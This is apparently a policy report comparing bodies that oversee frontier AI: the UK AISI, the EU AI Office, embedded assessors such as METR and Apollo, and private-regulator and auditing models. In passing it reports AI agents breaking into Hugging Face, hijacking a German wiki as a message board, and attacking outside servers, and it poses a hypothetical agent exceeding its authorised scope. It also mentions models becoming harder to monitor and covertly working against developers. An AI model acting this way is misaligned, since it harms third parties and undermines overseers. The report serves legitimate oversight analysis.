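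Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from AISI while making it available to a group of American organisations, so AISI missed the chance to test the model before anyone outside the company started using it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

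On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, a change described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. The reversal permits developers to share their models with AISI again but does not require them to.

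The episode was short, but it showed that AISI can test a model only if the developer is willing to share it and the developer's own government allows this. AISI had spent nearly three years building good relations with the companies, but these did not help when the US government objected. AISI could not test the model, even though its staff, money and computers were unaffected.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

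On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it. The directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain.

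The letter also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That article also credits the letter with saying that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer", but the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that these were Burnham's own words. In the passage he had just read out, the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could do this at all.

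The letter is a forecast by well-informed people who have tested many models, so it should carry some weight. But tests of today's models can't establish how quickly future ones will improve.

It is also some evidence that AISI can speak plainly in public. Its directors work for DSIT, which has a large stake in the AI industry's success, so they might have been tempted to write something more reassuring. DSIT has backed a fund for British AI companies with up to £500 million, promotes new data centres and has a partnership with Google Cloud, whose sister company Google DeepMind develops models that AISI tests.

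The warning suited the Prime Minister, however. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and he used the letter to launch four principles for an international agreement. AISI's independence would face a harder test if its staff found a serious fault in a model just as ministers were seeking investment from the model's developer.

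### Comparing the two institutes

| Requirement | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | More than 100 technical staff, who run their own tests | Skilled testers, but a small institute with no permanent director |
| Access | By agreement with developers; interrupted in September 2026 | By agreement with developers; the NSA has the leading role under Executive Order 14409 |
| Legal powers | Cannot compel access or block a release | Cannot compel access or block a release |
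| Resources | £66 million a year, plus priority use of public computers | $10 million a year |
| Independence | Part of a department that also promotes AI, but publishes much of its research | Reported informal line to the White House; public evaluations have stopped |

Britain's AISI is clearly the stronger institution for now, but America's CAISI has an important legal advantage. Its government has jurisdiction over the leading American developers, so Congress could give it a right of access that no foreign government could easily override. With more money and a stable director, CAISI could quite quickly become the more powerful of the two.

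Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help private British testing companies grow, and that it research ways to verify what AI agents do. AISI has a good start because several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. This work would continue even if a developer stopped cooperating. But it would not replace pre-deployment testing, because testers who first get a model on release day can't find its dangers before the public has it.

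The more direct solution is a legal right of access, which the EU's AI Office already has for models on the European market. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That is sensible for hiring software or a medical chatbot, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a regulator that steps in only once the model is being used that way is too late.

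Burnham's principles go further, calling for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies, and for incidents to be reported promptly. He hopes for a G20 agreement but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

A legal right of access could also reduce what AISI gets voluntarily. OpenAI gave it unprotected models and internal details partly because the two were working together, and a company facing a legal demand might hand over only what its lawyers thought necessary. The law could limit this by setting a minimum and letting developers share more. Parliament could then make access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This would work only if developers valued the British market enough to comply and the US government let them.

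## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a small staff

The EU has the legal right of access that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand a developer's records, test its models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine the company. The unit that does this work had 36 people when these powers took effect.

The Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as chemical attacks, cyber-attacks or AI acting outside human control.

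These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could investigate or punish anyone for ignoring them. Until then, the Commission depended on what companies chose to share. When OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, the Commission welcomed the offer but had no power to require access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

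### One imagined case, article by article

Suppose an American company sells a frontier model in Europe, and a Dutch firm uses it to build an agent that tests the security of the firm's own network. The agent keeps going beyond the machines it was told to test and attacking other companies' servers. The Dutch firm reports this to the AI Office.

The Office would probably start with Article 91, which covers documents and information. It could ask for the developer's risk assessment, its test results and any records of similar attacks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be punished for refusing to answer, even if its model turns out to be safe. In practice, the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de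 détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

The developer might send a summary that describes the risk as low and leaves out the failed tests. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. If the testers run the agent 200 times and it attacks an outside server in 9 of those runs, the Office has evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's account.

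Under Article 93, the Office can then ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Act calls this a "request", but refusing can lead to a fine. The developer might offer to add a check that stops the agent from contacting unapproved servers, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the attacks continued, the Commission could restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These steps would be hard to justify for a fault the company could fix in a week, but much easier to justify for a model that helped novices make a nerve agent. A recall works far better for a model on the company's own servers than for one that people have already downloaded.

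Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must hear its side and show that it acted intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's data protection authority lost its €746 million fine against Amazon because it had not assessed negligence.

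The imagined model was already on sale. If it had attacked the same servers during the developer's tests, the Office's powers would be less certain, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before release. The European Commission says developers must still notify it once they realise that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so the Office should at least know the model exists.

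### What the Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed to Euractiv that week that it had used its new powers for the first time.

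Some accounts give later dates. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's confirmation to a press briefing on 1 September, a week after the requests went out. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) covers the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's security incidents.

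Virkkunen described several topics in the August requests:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor a model's use after release

She did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close contact with some for months. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

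By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

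No formal case was open as of 6 December. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January, while a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". As far as is publicly known, the Office used Article 91 in its first four months but not the other three.

One obstacle is the exemption for research and testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising the New York Times, calls this a "murky area" for enforcement. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to rely on if a model involved was already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan,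 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. Reading the exemption too broadly would leave the Office unable to act on some of the most dangerous behaviour until a developer chose to release the model.

The Commission has been less cautious in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This threat may push companies to improve without a formal case, but it will lose force if they start to doubt the Commission would carry it out.

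### Who can report a problem

The Office has set up three ways for outsiders to report problems. Anyone, including a company, can use the complaint tool to report AI products that the Office supervises. Businesses that build on someone else's model, like the imagined Dutch firm, can use a separate channel if they suspect the model's developer of breaking the rules. The whistleblower tool is for people who work with developers. The Commission promises to treat all reports confidentially.

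The whistleblower tool could be the most valuable for frontier models, because a developer's employees see internal tests that customers can't. But many of these employees work in California, and EU law may do little to protect them from being fired. The complaint tool is better suited to visible faults, such as a chatbot that doesn't disclose it is an AI. The Act requires authorities to take complaints into account but does not entitle the complainant to a ruling.

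The Office also receives incident reports from developers, but news outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not. Both accounts seem to draw on the same warning by Regnier that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The confirmation is probably right, since The Next Web attributes it to Regnier by name. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

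OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to property was hardly serious. Hennis adds that the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that most relevant developers have signed, requires signatories to consider "near misses" when they reassess risks. The Act never mentions near misses, so developers may hold useful records that they have no duty to send to the Office. The Office could ask for those records under Article 91, and doing so routinely would give it earlier warnings than waiting for serious harm.

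### Thirty-six people

The figure of 36 covers only the unit that evaluates and supervises general-purpose models. By late September this unit had about 40 people, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises. The whole AI Office is much larger. In 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, but many of them support research, promote the use of AI or work on other parts of the Act.

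The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports. That would be more than four times the original 36 staff. These groups favour strict enforcement and can be expected to ask for a lot, but simple arithmetic supports their case for more staff.

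The Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, so it supervises at least that many developers. The unit's 36 people therefore amount to at most 1.2 per company. The work is not spread evenly, because a small firm with a modest model needs far less attention than OpenAI. But even if half the unit worked only on the five largest developers, each would have three or four officials watching it.

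AISI, by comparison, has tested about 13 models a year and now has more than 100 technical staff. At the same rate per person, 36 people could test four or five models a year. This estimate is rough because AISI had fewer people at first and spends much of its time on research. The EU unit, however, also has to read documents, answer developers' questions and prepare cases that will withstand a court challenge.

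More staff would not help much without the right expertise. A lawyer can spot a missing training-data summary but would need an engineer to notice that a developer's safety test was too easy.

### National authorities and the delayed rules

Most companies that use AI will deal with a national authority rather than the AI Office. The Office supervises AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products, and a separate EU supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

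Spain would therefore oversee a Spanish firm's hiring software built on an OpenAI model, while the Office would remain responsible for the model. If the software rejected qualified women, the Spanish authority would have to work out whether the firm's settings or the model was at fault. It could ask the Office to help get information from OpenAI, which would add to the Office's workload.

National authorities can request documents, evaluate products and impose fines, according to the European Parliament's research service (EP Think Tank, 2026). But many governments were slow to set them up. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point, which was due by 2 August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). More may have done so since. A country could also name a contact point and still lack the staff or expertise to investigate anything difficult.

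The authorities now have longer to prepare for the Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover products such as hiring software. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, changed the dates:

| AI products | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk products, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

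There was a practical case for waiting, because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready, and a firm that guessed wrong might have had to rebuild its product. But the delay leaves job applicants in 2027 with less protection, and they had no say in it. Equality and data protection law still protect them, though neither requires the same checks before an employer starts using hiring software.

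The amendments loosened the Act, but they also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. They did not change the Office's powers over general-purpose models, so its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to wait for the high-risk rules.

### Dialogue or enforcement

Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also reported the attack to the Office, so the reporting duty worked at least in part. But a regulator that learns of a serious incident when the public does, or later, has lost its best chance to limit the damage.

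The European Commission defends a more cooperative approach. On its AI Act Service Desk, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. It held such talks throughout the year before August 2026 and planned to continue or intensify them.

This is a sensible way for an office with a small staff to start. An engineer's explanation of a safety test in a meeting may be more useful than a lawyer's 50-page reply. Companies are also more likely to admit uncertainty if they don't expect an immediate fine, and talks can settle misunderstandings about new and vague rules before either side has spent months on a case.

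Talks work less well for things a company would rather not mention or doesn't know about. It took outside researchers, for example, to reveal what OpenAI's agents had done on RubyGems. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes in November also warns that the Act's most demanding duties rest largely on developers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model scored on a safety test.

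The Office could keep the discussions and also evaluate one frontier model each quarter under Article 92, sometimes choosing a model with no known problem. That pace would be ambitious but may be possible, judging by AISI's rate. Every developer would then have to prepare for the chance that the Office would check its answers.

### How competent the Office is

The Office's legal powers are much stronger than those of the British and American institutes. Unlike the FTC, it can also fine a company for a first violation. The law gives it strong powers to access models too, but it is not yet known to have forced a developer to open one, and the exemption for research makes it unclear whether those powers cover the earliest and riskiest stage of development.

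The Office's expertise is harder to judge. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on testing. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help. But panel members have other jobs, and contractors may also work for the companies they test. The Office therefore needs enough experts of its own to choose the right tests and recognise poor ones.

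Its clearest weakness is a lack of resources. Reaching the recommended 160 staff would require hiring 124 more people. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost less than €19 million a year, a small amount for the EU that would more than quadruple the unit's staff. Recruiting that many specialists on public salaries may be harder than funding them.

The Office is fairly independent of industry, since no developer funds it or can edit its findings. It is less independent politically, because it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates with the US government. The Act requires national authorities, by contrast, to act independently. According to the New York Times, the Commission's leaders were still undecided in September about stricter regulation, partly because of its possible economic and geopolitical costs. It may be legitimate to consider those costs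 when writing a law, but they should not determine whether a particular company is found to have broken it. If the Commission opens no case against OpenAI or Anthropic, it should publish its legal reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether the Act failed to cover the incidents or the Commission chose not to enforce it.

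## Independent assessors and other private overseers

Private assessors have none of the AI Office's legal powers, yet in the autumn of 2026 some of them arranged to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. Licensed private regulators, government-funded research centres and agents that users choose could also do some of the oversight. How far the public can rely on any of these bodies depends on who pays, who grants access, who controls publication and who can make a company act.

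### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that only a developer's staff use. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo wanted to work as an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a model it had not released, which supports the argument.

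Anthropic moved first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR is funded mainly by donations and has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

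Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors and their agency can order it to change what it does. METR cannot give Anthropic such orders, and it has access only as long as Anthropic consents.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answers no, partly for this reason and partly because METR has too few staff. The newsletter also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its people "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. An accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and AISI has them too. METR at least discloses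 them, but disclosure doesn't fix the other weakness, which is that the company can end the arrangement.

### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out how dangerous it thinks its models are, and METR was reviewing parts of them before any METR staff began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

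The October review covered misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that this claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

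They could not establish that the models were free of dangerous goals, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Nor were they confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds. If the models' limited abilities keep the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and Anthropic may not notice when too little is left.

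The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

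For its November assessments, METR had far more access and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But despite being inside the company, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

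This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

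With closer access, METR therefore learned more but could show less, so readers get a better-informed opinion that they cannot check. One solution would be for a public body such as AISI or the AI Office to read the full version and confirm that the redactions hide only what they should.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that assessors are ready to "verify" or "audit" anything on this subject. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and good scores on a company's tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra concludes that the evidence has to be open, because nobody can develop standards from private judgements. The November redactions show how hard it will be to make the evidence public.

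### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports |
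| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, limited to released models |

The most detailed public terms for an independent assessor are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and a workspace. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw written reasoning and review records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a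 safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which could matter a great deal. If it found that such a model was likely to attack outside companies, as one did in July, the finding would go to the board's committee but not to the public.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the arrangement. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limit what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently.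 If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Assessors may also struggle to have such conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

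Goodfire is the least like an overseer. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public needs a different kind of assessor to find out whether those models are safe.

OpenAI invited these groups voluntarily, and it probably would not have chosen them if it had expected only praise. Still, a voluntary arrangement is easiest to keep up while the findings are tolerable. Neither company's assessors can delay a launch, compel the company to hand over documents, or stop it from replacing them.

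### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to put legal force behind private overseers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments decide what results they want and let private companies compete to achieve them:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to deliver it.
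3. The law requires AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and each company chooses which.
4. The regulators devise their own rules, tests and monitoring tools.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fall short.

The regulated companies pay the private regulator, whose licence gives it the right to inspect them and impose requirements. This would solve two problems of the public agencies, because a private regulator could offer salaries closer to those of AI companies and change its methods without waiting for a legislature. Competition would reward private regulators that found cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety.

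But companies might prefer the most lenient regulator to the most efficient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, could take their business elsewhere, and got top grades for many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring outcomes. That works for common accidents. If the limit for self-driving taxis were one serious crash per million trips, three million trips without one would give about 95% confidence that a fleet was meeting it. Nobody can run the same check on the risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped they would provide.

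In 2025 a Californian bill, SB 813, proposed a version of this idea. State-approved private bodies would have certified AI developers, and early drafts gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it, but it would also have weakened liability, which Shavell's analysis suggests keeping alongside regulation. The bill did not pass that year. SB 53 did, and it requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators but does not require them to involve any. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to outside evaluation of their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

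### Auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in India tested what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, followed 473 plants for two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

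- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually were. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

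The trial gives good evidence that private auditors can be honest if the arrangements allow it. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. It also depended on a state regulator that could punish plants.

OpenAI's assessors avoid part of Gujarat's problem, since Transluce takes no money from the company. But OpenAI picked the four groups and approves Transluce's individual staff. An assessor that hopes for a second, deeper project has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if it is unpaid. A closer copy of the Gujarat system would charge every frontier developer a fee, put the money in a fund, and have a public body assign the assessors.

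Repeating an assessor's work would be harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. Engineers can put a second probe in a chimney, but two expert teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model is hiding something. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Random assignment would also need more qualified assessors than now exist. With five developers and five assessors, for example, everyone would soon know everyone else. Back-checks could start with results that are easy to repeat, such as whether a known jailbreak still works.

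### Research centres that work for the government

The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have government-funded research centres check the assessments made under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint the centres, which could include the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

Government agencies would still make the decisions, based on the centres' assessments. The proposal compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. FedRAMP divides the work similarly, but a cloud company seeking approval normally hires and pays its own assessor. The research centres would be closer to Gujarat's reformed auditors in how they are paid.

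An extra assessor adds time and expense. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time may be the bigger difficulty, given the order's 30-day limit on access. The centres could not compel a developer to take part. They would make the government's judgement more reliable, but the public would learn little about it because much of what the centres found would be classified.

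### Delegates that users choose

These overseers all act for the public as a whole, but a user can also appoint someone to act for her alone. California's privacy law lets people authorise an agent to ask companies to delete their data or stop selling it. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, does this through an app called Permission Slip. The agent needs no special access, because the law obliges companies to respond and a regulator can penalise those that don't. For some requests, though, the company may ask the user to prove her identity to it directly, so she still has to do some of the work.

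A data fiduciary would go further by managing someone's data permissions over time, with a legal duty to put her interests first. It could bargain for thousands of members at once and, if enough people joined, refuse terms that individuals lack the bargaining power to refuse. India has moved in this direction with rules, published in November 2025, for registered "consent managers", which must act in a fiduciary capacity towards users and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want their data.

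Software could take over the same job at almost no cost. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, start from a proposal by Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu that courts stop enforcing terms buried in documents nobody reads. Companies would then have to ask for extra permissions briefly and clearly. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even a few paragraphs, and expect many to hand the task to an "automated consumer agent". The user would tell the agent in ordinary language what she wants to avoid, and it would reject any terms that conflict with her instructions.

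Unlike a universal opt-out signal, such an agent could apply finer preferences, such as sharing health data with a hospital but not with an insurer. Accuracy is a concern. CLAUDETTE, an earlier research system trained on fifty consumer contracts, detected 80% of potentially unfair clauses. If a contract had five such clauses and the misses were independent, CLAUDETTE would catch all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Today's models probably do better, but reading a contract, however accurately, cannot show whether the company complies with it.

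Pasquale and Carter worry more about who will supply the agents. Companies that profit from personal data could build lenient agents and promote them heavily. App stores run by firms with the same interest could rank strict agents low. Most people would keep whatever came with their phone, so a few companies' default settings would determine how much privacy the public has, which is what Pasquale and Carter mean by privatising data protection policy. A legislature might have set stricter limits, but the companies could say that every user's own agent had agreed.

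They argue that users should reject biased agents and governments should regulate deceptive ones. Regulation is more realistic, because an agent's bias is difficult to see from a single decision. A regulator could give every popular agent the same instructions and hundred contracts, then publish how often each one accepted terms its user had ruled out.

Even a faithful agent could leave people collectively worse off. Pasquale and Carter describe a bank that offers a small one-time discount to customers who let its app track what they do in other apps. Each customer may reasonably accept, but once enough of them have, the bank knows a great deal about its customers' lives and may earn far more from that knowledge than it paid. As one remedy, they consider a rule that people receive about two-thirds of what their data is worth, in advance or as royalties. They expect companies to respond by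 hiring valuation experts to make the data look nearly worthless, so the enforcer would need its own experts.

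## Keeping an agency accountable to the people it acts for

A public that hands oversight to an agency still has to check that the agency does the work well. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent (here a person or institution, not software) but cannot watch all of the work, and the agent may want different things. For example, a homeowner has this problem with a builder who can hide poor wiring behind a wall.

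*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, identifies three costs of delegation: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on showing that it can be trusted, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal would not have made. Extra monitoring is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. If half of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's model unit spent their time reporting to politicians, only 18 would be left to supervise developers.

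Judging an agency by the wrong measure can also make it serve people worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for the easily measured part of a job can lead an agent to neglect the rest. An AI agency judged by the number of models it tests could rush the tests, and one judged by the fines it imposes could pursue small companies that can't afford good lawyers.

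### Capture by industry

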